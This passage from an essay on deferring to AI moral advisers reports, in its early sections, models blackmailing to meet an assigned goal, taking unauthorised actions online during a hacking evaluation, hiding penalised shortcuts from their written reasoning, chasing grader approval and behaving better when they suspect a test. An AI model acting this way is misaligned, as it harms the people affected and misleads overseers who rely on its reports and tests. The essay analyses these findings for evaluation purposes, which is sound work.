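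Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) was less hopeful than the advice experiment might suggest. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and several barely worked. But it means the officials shouldn't assume the adviser's moral training carried over just because one method did in an experiment. They would need evidence about the method the developer actually used.

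### Hiding what the checker penalises

Under the approval hypothesis, a model will improve where someone is checking, but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, a developer might penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the work, and apply the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Before this training, the model might take shortcuts on 50 of 100 tasks and mention 40 of those shortcuts in its reasoning. Afterwards, it might take shortcuts on 45 tasks and mention only 10.

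Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the problem was mostly solved. This can happen without the model planning any deception, because training makes penalised behaviour rarer, and the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without writing about it.

Something similar could happen to the insect adviser. Suppose its reasoning sometimes mentions that ministers would prefer not to upset farmers, and raters give it lower scores for this. Future versions might stop considering ministers' preferences, or they might keep considering them but stop mentioning them. The officials would see the same improvement either way, so they should ask the developer whether it has ever trained the adviser on its written reasoning as well as its final answers.

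Another reason that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less informative is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a poorer guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, even where this isn't what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression from using the model, but if it is right, a government that uses an AI to mark its adviser's answers should worry.

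### Judging well and acting badly

A model can also see what is wrong with an action and take it anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in the summer of 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was examining its hacking skills. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed this and some earlier incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

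The dilemma about Kyle shows what motivated reasoning can look like. One model quoted by Kutasov and colleagues recognised that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but called this an ethical grey area and decided that its assigned goal mattered more.

A test of moral verdicts might have credited the model with recognising that blackmail is wrong. The educated-opinion hypothesis easily explains how the model could still commit blackmail, since a model can learn what people say about it without learning to act accordingly. But the behaviour is also consistent with real moral competence that the model doesn't use while carrying out a task. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition applies here too.

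This matters even for an adviser, because ministers rarely ask for a moral verdict and nothing else. They might ask for a plan to double insect production by 2030, and an adviser that would condemn a cruel method of slaughter if asked about it could recommend the same method because it is cheap. The officials should give the adviser ordinary policy tasks that involve a moral problem the request doesn't mention, and compare its recommendations with what it says when they ask about the problem directly.

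In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training a model to give better advice also made it behave better, so a gap between advice and behaviour is not inevitable. But they tested behaviour separately, and inferring it from the advice would have been a mistake.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model suspects that it is being tested, its record may show only how it behaves during tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem with Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with thinking it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

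This is strong evidence for the approval hypothesis in that case, because the tests stayed the same and the main change was whether the model thought it was being tested. The 8 per cent figure is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because suppressing a pattern may have had other effects on it. The true figure could also be higher, since the researchers only partly removed the model's suspicion. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its tests, which is a second reason it would do better on them than elsewhere.

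Asking the adviser whether it thinks it is in a test may not help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. When the researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings. Officials who can use the adviser only through a chat window can't see its internal activity, so they would have to rely on the developer to check it.

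A list of 200 short moral questions with clear answers is easy to recognise as a test. Suppose the adviser recognises 180 of them and answers those perfectly, but on questions it takes to be real it tells ministers what they want to hear 8 per cent of the time. Only 20 of the 200 questions could then reveal the fault, and the chance that none of them does is

0.92²⁰ ≈ 19 per cent

Even if one or two did, the officials would probably treat them as occasional mistakes. They would learn more by hiding test questions in the adviser's everyday work, with the same long files and untidy wording that ministers use.

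## What is lost by deferring to a reliable adviser

Suppose the officials hide their test questions well, rule out imitation and flattery, and have good reason to think that the adviser is right nine times in ten on questions like the one about insects. The adviser still recommends a ban. Would anything be wrong with taking its word?

An example that Sliwa discusses makes many people think that something is lost by deferring to a reliable adviser. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises some moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it only because the friend said so. Howell is similarly uneasy about Google Morals, a moral app he imagines, although he happily lets a map app find him a tofu sandwich in New York.

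*Pessimists* hold that deferring on moral questions is defective in a way that deferring on other questions is not, and *optimists* deny this. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism on which moral deference needs a special reason to justify it, while most non-moral deference doesn't. Nobody minds if you let a friend calculate the tip out of laziness, but most people would think less of you if, out of laziness, you let her decide for you whether a war is just.

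This kind of pessimism still allows a lot of deference. Howell thinks someone who can't learn a moral fact any other way without substantial sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, since otherwise she is likely to do something wrong. He claims only that it would have been better to learn the fact without deferring. He also thinks the fault lies in the person who defers, not in the act of deferring.

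### Knowing something because an adviser said it

A simpler objection is that nobody can gain moral knowledge from testimony. If so, Eleanor has acquired only an opinion. Hills treats this objection as separate from the explanations that pessimists about moral testimony now favour. One version of the objection is that nobody can independently check a moral adviser.

Howell replies that we rarely demand such checks. People believe a stranger's directions without first establishing that the stranger is reliable. If every source of knowledge had to be checked against another, the second would have to be checked against a third, and so on, and nobody would know anything.

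There are two problems with using disagreement as a reason to distrust moral testimony in particular. First, almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun, yet someone who had to ask about that would seem worse than Eleanor. Second, if disagreement ruled out learning moral truths from other people, it would also cast doubt on our own moral intuitions, because other people's intuitions conflict with ours.

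Howell's other reply involves amnesia. If you forgot your wife's name and found it in your old diary, you would believe the diary. But if you forgot your moral views and found an entry saying that abortion is wrong, adopting that view on the diary's authority seems odd. Distrust of the source can't explain the oddness, because your past self had no motive to deceive you and was probably as good a judge as you are now.

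Fileva adds that we don't need certified moral experts to learn from testimony. We need only people more reliable than we are, and most of us know some. By the same reasoning, a minister with good grounds for trusting the adviser could come to know that a ban is right. Most pessimists would accept this but say she still lacks something.

### Understanding why insect farming is wrong

Suppose a ban is right because even very faint suffering counts in proportion to the number of animals that feel it. If a minister's adviser tells her only "Yes, ban it," she doesn't learn that reason. On Hills's account, she lacks moral understanding, which consists of the abilities to follow, give and extend moral explanations.

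| Ability | Can the minister do it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why insect farming is wrong | Possibly, but the verdict alone doesn't help her |
| Explain it in her own words | No. If a farmer asks, she can only cite the adviser |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Not reliably. Told that faint suffering adds up, she may not see that it adds up to a ban |
| Give the reason when told the conclusion | No. She might guess that the adviser was worried about disease |
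| Draw the right conclusion about a similar case | No. She doesn't know what to do about shrimp farms |
| Give the right reason in a similar case | No. Told that shrimp farming is also wrong, she couldn't explain why |

These gaps would cause trouble as soon as she had to draft the law. The verdict doesn't settle whether the ban should cover silkworms or bees, and she has no principle from which to work it out. She can ask again, so the practical damage is limited as long as the adviser remains available and reliable.

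Hills's objection is partly practical, but she also thinks that a virtuous person is an authority on what is right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, a talk on her view, describes such a person as "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one. Hills also thinks that an action has an important kind of moral worth only if the person doing it understands why it is right. The minister could therefore do the right thing about insects without deserving much credit for it.

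However, we often trust our own moral judgement without understanding it. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. They usually can't explain the difference, and philosophers have struggled to explain it too. Fileva points out that few philosophers object to people relying on such intuitions. If the problem with deference were a lack of understanding, relying on these intuitions should be a problem too.

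In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira use two imaginary cases to test whether deferring seems suspicious because it leaves you without understanding. In one, you know that a neurosurgeon will erase all memory of your deliberations after you decide, so whether or not you defer, you will end up without understanding. In the other, a panel of excellent moral philosophers will discuss the question with you afterwards, so you will end up with understanding either way. Deferring still seems suspicious to them in both cases.

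They also ask what kind of duty a duty to understand morality could be. You have a duty to keep your promises on every occasion, but you can fulfil a duty to develop your talents by doing enough, such as learning to cook or to play the harmonica. A duty to understand morality looks more like the duty to develop your talents, so someone who has spent her life on moral philosophy has surely done enough to be allowed to defer once.

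Even if understanding is valuable, refusing to listen may not produce it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post about Hills's view, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge and that understanding matters to virtue. But this shows that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, not that it is bad. A minister who refuses to hear the adviser's answer about insects understands them no better than before, and knows less than she would have if she had listened.

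In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa disputes Hills's definition of moral understanding. She takes it to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks a list of skills in handling explanations leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may have learned a great deal about dignity that she can't put into words.

### Character, norms and practical wisdom

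Howell agrees that deference often leaves people without understanding, but argues that this can't be all that is wrong with it. He describes three people:

- **Urkel** has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google Morals basic questions, such as whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and works out the rest for himself.
- **Alastair** has strong intuitions and a carefully worked-out theory. He can defend his verdicts against anyone, but they are sometimes wrong because he made a subtle mistake somewhere.
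- **Ursula** can't explain much and doesn't follow sophisticated arguments. She reliably does the right thing, feels as she should and gives good advice.

Urkel understands more than the other two by Hills's standard, because someone can understand why something is wrong only if it is wrong, and Alastair's views contain errors. But Howell thinks Urkel lacks the connection that both of them have between their moral beliefs and their intuitions and feelings.

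Howell argues that virtues combine beliefs, feelings and dispositions to act, and that testimony supplies only the belief. His example is someone indifferent to opera who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. She may now know this and still have no desire to hear it. Similarly, someone who learns from an app that she should give to the poor may feel only a selfish pang when she does. A minister who accepts that flies' suffering matters but feels nothing about it might sign the ban and never ask whether anyone enforces it.

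Kant describes a man so overcome by his own sorrow that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who still helps people out of duty. The man seems to be a counterexample to Howell's view, but Howell can accept that his action is admirable. Howell claims only that the man would be better if he cared.

Robert Hopkins, another leading pessimist, thinks the problem is that testimony may make moral knowledge available to us, but a norm forbids us to use it unless we grasp the moral grounds ourselves. Fileva gives an example of how such a norm can work outside ethics. If two academics are reviewing a manuscript for a journal, simply adopting the other's verdict would be inappropriate for either of them, even if she knows her colleague is better qualified. Her colleague's verdict is good evidence of the manuscript's quality, but the journal asked for her own assessment.

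A government might have a similar duty to judge for itself. Howell considers the idea that people who defer aren't doing their job, like a surgeon who arrives with a medical textbook. He rejects it as a general explanation because ordinary people never took on the job of working out moral truth. Ministers did choose their job, but it includes getting good advice, and they routinely defer to economists and engineers. Their duty to judge for themselves may therefore depend on whether voters also expect them to reach their own moral conclusions.

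Roger Crisp objects that deference doesn't lead to practical wisdom, the settled ability to judge what a situation calls for. According to Fileva, who reports his argument, people who defer can still gain moral knowledge from others and use it to act rightly.

Fileva thinks all these accounts focus too much on the individual. She traces our unease to a commitment to "collective moral governance", in which each person has a role in the moral community. It therefore matters how many people defer. One puzzled voter who takes the adviser's word about insects does little harm, but if ministers, farmers, campaigners and journalists all do the same, nobody is left to argue with the adviser.

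### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks that pessimists have chosen unusual examples. Most people who ask for moral advice have to decide something soon, like her couple planning a wedding. She also describes Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone. If Anna tells her family where she is going, they will be very worried, but if she avoids their questions, she may be lying to them. Anna keeps changing her mind, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. That seems sensible, and people do it all the time.

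Sliwa argues that other cases seem so bad partly because they reveal ignorance. An adult who needs to ask whether burning cats for fun is wrong doesn't know something he should, but asking didn't cause his ignorance and may be the best thing he can do about it. Thoughtful people can't settle the insect question, however, so needing advice about it is nothing to be ashamed of.

Pessimists can reply that Anna may not be deferring at all. If she weighs her friend's opinion along with her own reasons, she still relies partly on her own judgement. If she acts on that opinion because she has to leave tomorrow, the deadline excuses her. To test pessimism, we have to imagine that she believes she ought to tell her family solely because her friend said so, and will go on believing it indefinitely, which makes her case much more like Eleanor's.

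Some pessimists also use an example that resembles the government's situation. Andy has often investigated the moral verdicts of Susan, a moral philosopher, and has always come to agree with her. He now believes that euthanasia is generally permissible just because she says so. These pessimists accept that he knows this, given her record, but still find his deference troubling. If they are right, even a perfect track record can't remove every objection to deferring.

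David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If an expert is less likely to be wrong than you are, this duty can make deferring permissible, admirable or even obligatory. The reason is clearest when you consider those whom a mistake would harm. If a minister insists on her own judgement, she gets the benefit of thinking for herself, but farmers or insects bear the extra risk.

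To see how much this matters, suppose she would be right 60 per cent of the time by herself and 90 per cent of the time if she deferred. Let *H* be the harm that a wrong decision does to others, and let *L* be whatever she loses in understanding or character by deferring. Thinking for herself has an expected harm of 0.4*H*, and deferring has one of 0.1*H*. Deferring is therefore better if

*L* < 0.4*H* − 0.1*H* = 0.3*H*

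When a friend asks whether to apologise for a tactless joke, *H* is small, and working out the answer without the adviser might well be worth a higher risk of error. A wrong decision about insect farming could ruin blameless farmers or let trillions of animals suffer. It is hard to believe that the moral development of a few ministers matters more than 30 per cent of that harm.

Moderate pessimists can accept this conclusion. Fileva agrees that high stakes can justify deference and notes that Hills also allows for exceptions. So the two sides disagree less about what the minister should do than about whether she should regret having to do it.

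Enoch thinks that some regret would be appropriate, because we want people to respond emotionally to the particular things that make an act wrong, such as an animal's pain, and not just to its wrongness. Someone who defers may be able to respond only to the wrongness. Enoch also thinks that our unease about moral testimony is one example of a wider unease about opaque evidence, from which we can learn that something is wrong but not why.

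Fileva objects that we don't always expect such emotions. A person can hear about a disaster in a distant country and judge how bad it is without feeling distraught, and nobody thinks the judgement improper. Almost everyone has weak feelings about insects, including people who have thought hard about the question, so a minister who waited for the right emotion before acting might wait a long time.

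### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira have a different explanation of why deference looks suspicious. In their example, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. For this to be purely moral deference, Stephanie must know no more about the facts than John does, and neither of them can be biased, tired or drunk. That makes them *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are equally familiar with the evidence and equally good at judging it. Abandoning your own judgement for that of an equal is unreasonable on any subject.

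Even philosophers who think we should compromise when we disagree don't recommend total deference. If you are 80 per cent confident that a ban is right and an equally good judge is 40 per cent confident, they might advise you to move to 60, but they wouldn't advise you to move all the way to 40.

If this explains our unease, then the unease doesn't properly apply to the government's adviser, which in this section is a much better judge than the officials. Davia and Palmira don't deny that there are moral experts, or that deferring to one can be above suspicion.

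But two sober, unbiased people may not be equally good judges, since one may have more experience or better training. Deferring to the better judge on a purely moral question can still seem odd.

Deferring to a group of peers can seem odd too. Suppose ten people are each right 60 per cent of the time on some yes-or-no moral question, and they judge independently. You disagree with the other nine. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds that the nine are right are

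(0.6 / 0.4)⁹ × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1

That is a probability of about 96 per cent. Many people would still be uneasy about someone who switched sides solely because of those odds and couldn't say what was wrong with her original view. So equality between the adviser and the person advised can't explain all of that unease.

### When understanding and correct belief conflict

Suppose again that insect farming is wrong because very faint suffering adds up, and consider two officials who license insect farms. Helen has studied the question for two years and concluded that suffering below a certain intensity never counts, however many creatures feel it. She can explain her view and answer every objection her colleagues raise. She approves a company's application to farm a billion flies. Mark, who has no view of his own, asks the adviser about the next application and refuses it, but he cannot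 explain why the farm would be wrong.

Helen understands her own theory, but by Hills's definition she doesn't understand why the farm is acceptable, because the farm isn't acceptable. She is in Alastair's position. We might admire her more than Mark and prefer her as a teacher, but we would choose Mark to handle the applications if we cared about getting them right.

Helen's skill at applying reasons to new cases, which is supposed to be a benefit of understanding, would spread her mistake. She would approve shrimp farms too, if shrimps' suffering is just as faint. If ten new cases depended on whether faint suffering counts, she would get all ten wrong, while Mark could expect to get nine right by asking an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time.

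Helen's one important advantage is that she has reasons, so a critic can look for a flaw in them and perhaps change her mind. Nobody can argue with Mark about insects, and if a new version of the adviser were much worse, he would still refuse or approve applications as it told him to. For any single decision, correct belief matters more than understanding, but understanding lets people correct mistakes when the source of their beliefs fails.

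### Whether a machine can stand behind its words

Some objections apply only to artificial advisers. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam is torn, so he consults an app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

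Sparrow thinks that Adam's reasoning is shallow, unlike that of Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, or Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can console himself that he followed good advice, but Adam can't, because any remorse he comes to feel will be about his own decision.

Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character, whereas a mathematical answer has the same value whoever gives it. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. People with moral authority "stand behind" their words, because they speak seriously, accept that others may hold them responsible, and have lived in ways that show they understand what is at stake. A machine has no such life, and no face or voice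 that could show whether it is wise or glib, so Sparrow concludes that its advice can have no more authority than a book's.

He also denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, so he would reject this section's starting assumption. But one can accept much of what he says about authority and still think that some advisers are right more often than others.

The ethicist Nikolaj Møller replies to him in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. Møller argues that readers often judge an author to be wise without seeing their face or hearing their voice, and that a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can give valuable moral advice. He also imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter who speaks without authority but is an excellent judge of Christian morality. People who know how well Henry judges have good reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes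 that good judgement is what matters.

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes Sparrow's story by giving Adam an AI called Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, time is running out, and no human knows him as well as Hal does. Asking Hal what he should do, given his own values and his father's, no longer seems shallow. Gogoshin adds that even a message on a tea towel can be worth taking seriously.

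Hal helps Adam apply values he already has, which Howell would call derivative deference. Ministers who rely on the insect adviser may have to adopt a value they don't have, so Gogoshin's example gives less support for doing so. On the other hand, Sparrow's example is persuasive in large part because the patient is Adam's father. A minister has no personal relationship with the flies, and we expect her to make the decision any good minister would make.

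Sparrow, Gogoshin and Møller all think whoever takes the advice remains responsible for the decision. If the ban turns out to be a terrible mistake, the minister can't pass the blame to the adviser. The minister also loses a safeguard that human advisers provide. Gogoshin observes that imagining how guilty we would feel often makes us act better, and a friend who may have to live with the results of her advice has that reason to be careful. A strong track record would partly make up for losing this safeguard, because it is evidence that the adviser gets things right without the prospect of guilt.

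### Losing the skill of moral judgement

People who let an AI make their moral decisions may become worse at making them. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise this worry about AI that takes over decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, sets out the Aristotelian argument behind it:

1. Reasoning well, which includes practical wisdom, is the distinctive function of human beings.
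2. We become virtuous by reasoning well over a long time.
3. Having virtues and exercising them is part of what it is to be happy.
4. So people who stop exercising practical wisdom lose part of a good life, even if someone else makes better decisions for them.

If happiness consists partly in exercising good judgement, as Aristotle thought, then deferring to an AI would be a loss even if the AI never made a mistake. Someone who rejects that view could still worry that people who defer will become worse at moral judgement, because people learn to judge by practising.

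Yang replies that people won't defer often enough to do serious damage. Yang argues that artificial agents can't bear responsibility, because they lack the emotions that let people recognise what matters morally. People therefore can't shift responsibility onto them, which gives people a reason to stay involved in decisions. Working with such an agent could even improve people's judgement, for example if it points out conflicts between values and suggests alternatives.

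Responsibility gives people a reason to stay involved, but they don't always act on it. Adam was responsible for the decision about his father and let the app make it anyway. A busy minister who has agreed with the adviser 50 times may only glance at its 51st recommendation, even though Yang's argument shows why she shouldn't.

For a government, losing the skill would also damage the evidence for deferring, because officials have to mark the adviser's answers each time the developer releases a new version. If the officials are right on 95 per cent of 200 yes-or-no questions, they will give a perfect adviser 190 marks and an adviser that shares all their mistakes 200. If years of deferring reduce their accuracy to 80 per cent, the perfect adviser will get only 160 while the other still gets 200, so the worse adviser's lead will grow from 10 marks to 40.

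They could slow the decline by regularly deciding some cases without help. If the adviser is more reliable than they are, they will probably get more of those cases wrong, so it would make sense to practise on decisions that matter less than the ban, or on past cases whose outcome they can no longer affect.

### Understanding that comes later, or never

Someone who defers now can still come to understand later. Children start by accepting what their elders tell them about right and wrong, and Howell thinks their moral knowledge becomes less feeble as they learn the reasons. He worries about a belief that stays isolated from everything else the person thinks and feels. A minister could halt new insect farms on the adviser's word and then spend a year studying the question.

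Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching that fit these stages. *Transmission* is ordinary learning from testimony, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while *propagation* gives her first-hand knowledge. Fileva suggests a way to tell whether someone has moved from second-hand to first-hand knowledge. A belief based on understanding can survive even if the person who first suggested it changes their mind. After a year, officials could ask the minister whether she would still support the halt if the adviser reversed its recommendation. If she would reverse her view just because the adviser did, she is still deferring.

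She could also take less on trust. Urkel asks Google Morals only for basic moral judgements and does the rest of the reasoning himself. Similarly, the minister could accept from the adviser only the premise that very faint suffering counts in proportion to numbers. She could then draft exceptions for silkworms or bees, work out what to do about shrimps, and explain the ban to farmers. She still couldn't defend the premise to a farmer who rejected it. Howell finds this kind of deference, foundational deference, the most troubling, but it is far more useful for making coherent law than a bare verdict.

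But perhaps no human could ever understand why a ban is right, because the explanation is too long to follow or requires weighing more considerations than anyone can keep in mind. Refusing to defer would then not help anyone understand the ban. Pessimists already allow deference by children and by adults who can't work out an answer for themselves, and on this question everyone would be in that position.

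The other losses would become permanent. Farmers would have to obey a law nobody could explain, and officials would have to consult the adviser about every new kind of farm. If the adviser had made a mistake about insects, officials could never find it by thinking harder about the adviser's reasons, so they would need much stronger evidence of its reliability before relying on it.

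## Deciding how much weight to give the advice

The government doesn't have to choose between obeying the adviser and ignoring it. An official who reads its recommendation of a ban can use it in three ways:

- She can replace her own reasons with it and believe whatever the adviser says.
- She can add it to her own reasons, as one more piece of evidence.
- She can give the verdict no weight and use the adviser only as a source of reasons, which she judges for herself.

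A person defers fully when the advice replaces her own reasons, and partially when she adds it to them. If she merely considers the adviser's reasons, she isn't deferring.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that a recognised authority's view should replace your own reasons, a position known as *preemptionism*. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange asks whether preemptionism is right for AI. The main argument for it, based on track records, is that if an adviser is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own judgement will only make you less accurate.

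Suppose an official would get 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the adviser would get 90, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those. If the official always follows the adviser, she gets 90 right. If she overrides it in a third of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be wrong 12 times and right twice, so she gets 80 right.

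This assumes she can't tell which disagreements she is right about. Suppose that in five of them she knows something the adviser doesn't, such as the result of a new experiment on flies, and that she is right in four of those five. If she overrides the adviser only in those five, she gets 93 right.

Lange therefore prefers adding an authority's advice to your own reasons over replacing them with it, and argues that the standard objections to preemptionism are even more serious for AI. An authority may not have considered everything you know, and an AI's impressive results can make people assume that it has. People who trust the wrong authority may never find out, especially if an AI also shapes what they read. A doctor who replaces her own reading of a scan with an AI's unexplained diagnosis no longer has any basis for her belief except the AI. Language models offer explanations, but as earlier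 sections noted, these may have little to do with how a model reached its verdict.

In practice, Lange's rule is to defer to a proven AI authority unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistakes;
- a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees;
- you have reasons of your own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

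When none of these exceptions applies, the rule gives much the same result as replacement, so the dispute is mainly about the exceptions. The first exception probably covers the insect question, because the officials validated their adviser only on questions they could check. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference. Those that read medical images come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and have a narrow, well-defined task. A general moral adviser has not been through such trials and does not have such a task.

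### Using the adviser as a source of reasons

In their paper on the design of moral advisers, Landes and colleagues distinguish *authority machines*, which people are meant to obey, from *inspiration machines*, which help people make up their own minds. The first might tell you to order the vegan pizza, while the second might ask why you would choose it over the steak. The user's attitude matters as much as the wording. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can be an implicit order, and a flat assertion can be useful if the user treats it as a claim to test.

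An unreliable adviser can still be a source of inspiration. In one example, a researcher's colleague has a running joke that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke prompts her to think back over her draft, and she realises that she really did make a mistake. Officials could learn from an AI in the same way, even if its record on checkable questions were no evidence of its reliability on uncheckable ones.

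The record can still help officials decide which arguments deserve their limited time. In a related example, a biologist laughs when a joker asks whether she ran the right tests, but she checks when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. Similarly, a score of 190 could be a good reason to spend an afternoon on the adviser's argument about insects. It takes much less evidence to justify examining the argument than to justify believing its conclusion.

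Landes and colleagues favour a *Socratic* adviser, which mostly asks questions. They contrast it with an *exhaustive* adviser, which makes the whole decision, and an *auxiliary* one, which applies values the user has entered and warns her about her biases. An auxiliary adviser doesn't push her to question those values, so if ministers who had never thought about insects set one up, it would probably give insects no weight.

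Inspiration is limited by the official's own ability to judge. The adviser might point out that she has ignored how farmers kill the insects, and she can look into that. But if it asks whether a trillion faint harms add up to a great one, she may think about it for months and still not know. She then has to decide whether the adviser's own answer should count for anything.

### How far one answer should move an official

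Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that a ban is unnecessary, and the adviser says that a ban is right. Let *r* be the adviser's reliability on questions like this, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, her new confidence that a ban is unnecessary should be

0.6(1 − *r*) / (0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*)

| Adviser's reliability | Her confidence that a ban is unnecessary, after the advice |
|---|---|
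| 52% | about 58% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | about 33% |
| 90% | about 14% |

The officials put the adviser's reliability at 52 per cent when they couldn't tell whether it was competent, copying educated opinion or seeking approval. At that level, its answer should barely affect her view. At 90 per cent, it should change her mind if it disagrees with her. She is 60 per cent confident in her own view, so the adviser's answer should outweigh it only if the adviser is more than 60 per cent reliable.

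If she replaced her reasons with the verdict of a 90 per cent reliable adviser, her confidence that a ban is unnecessary would fall to 10 per cent, close to the 14 per cent she would reach by adding the verdict to her reasons. But if she had been 95 per cent confident because of a finding the adviser hadn't seen, replacing her reasons would still take her to 10 per cent, while adding the verdict to them would leave her at 68.

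The formula treats her reasons and the adviser's verdict as separate evidence. If her 60 per cent came from articles that the adviser also learned from, she and the adviser may be making the same mistakes, so she can't simply combine her estimate with its verdict.

How much weight the advice deserves also depends on whether the adviser leans one way. Suppose it recommends a ban 95 per cent of the time when a ban is right and 85 per cent of the time when it isn't. If it recommends a ban, her confidence that a ban is unnecessary should fall only from 60 to about 57 per cent. If it advises against a ban, her confidence should rise to about 82 per cent.

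### A ban, no ban or a pause

What the government should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose officials rate the harm on a single scale, with 100 for allowing insect farming when a ban is right and 60 for banning it when a ban is unnecessary. They could also pause the industry for two years, which they rate at 30 if a ban is right, because some farming continues, and 15 if it isn't. The expected harm of each option is the sum of its harm in each case multiplied by the probability of that case.

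| Option | Cost if a ban is right | Cost if a ban is unnecessary | Expected cost if the adviser is 52% reliable | Expected cost if the adviser is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| No ban | 100 | 0 | 42 | 86 |
| Pause | 30 | 15 | 21 | 28 |

The official should support a ban if the adviser is 90 per cent reliable. If it is 52 per cent reliable, she should support a pause, as she would have done without advice. The adviser would have to be about 69 per cent reliable for its recommendation to move her from a pause to a ban. She could expect that level of reliability only if she had initially thought it slightly more likely than not that the adviser was morally competent.

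The table flatters the pause, because it assumes that the government will make the right decision when the pause ends. If it has learned nothing by then, it will face the same choice again and will have paid for the pause as well. With the less reliable adviser, the best immediate decision is a ban, at an expected cost of 34.8, and the pause costs 21.3. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of settling the question in the meantime is more than

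21.3 / 34.8 ≈ 61 per cent

If the pause cost half as much, perhaps because it stopped only new farms from opening, a 31 per cent chance would be enough. Two years of research could show that flies can't suffer, which would settle the matter for most people, but if flies can suffer, the moral question would remain.

Making a mistake easier to undo can matter more than finding a better adviser. If the government compensated farmers and paid them to keep their equipment, the loss from a mistaken ban might be 20 instead of 60. The expected loss from a ban would then be about 12, which is lower than the pause's, even with the 52 per cent reliable adviser. If the industry is allowed to grow, nobody can compensate the insects for any harm, and changing course becomes harder each year as more jobs depend on the industry.

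The table's figures for how bad each mistake would be are themselves moral judgements. If wrongly allowing insect farming were rated 1,000 instead of 100, a ban would be better than no ban even if there were only a 6 per cent chance that banning was right. An official who takes that figure from the adviser is deferring to it again, so she should choose the figures herself and check whether her decision stays the same across a range of them.

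### How people respond to moral advice from AI

People say they trust moral advice less when it comes from an AI. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025). In the first, participants read dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding people hidden in a cellar, then read a recommendation from a human or an AI. They trusted the AI less even when it gave the same advice, and were more willing to blame someone for following the AI's advice.

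Participants who agreed with the AI's advice were also less likely to expect to agree with their adviser again than those who agreed with a human's. Myers and Everett suggest that people think good advice is more likely to be a fluke when it comes from an AI. If so, people already hesitate to infer from an AI's past answers that its next one will be right.

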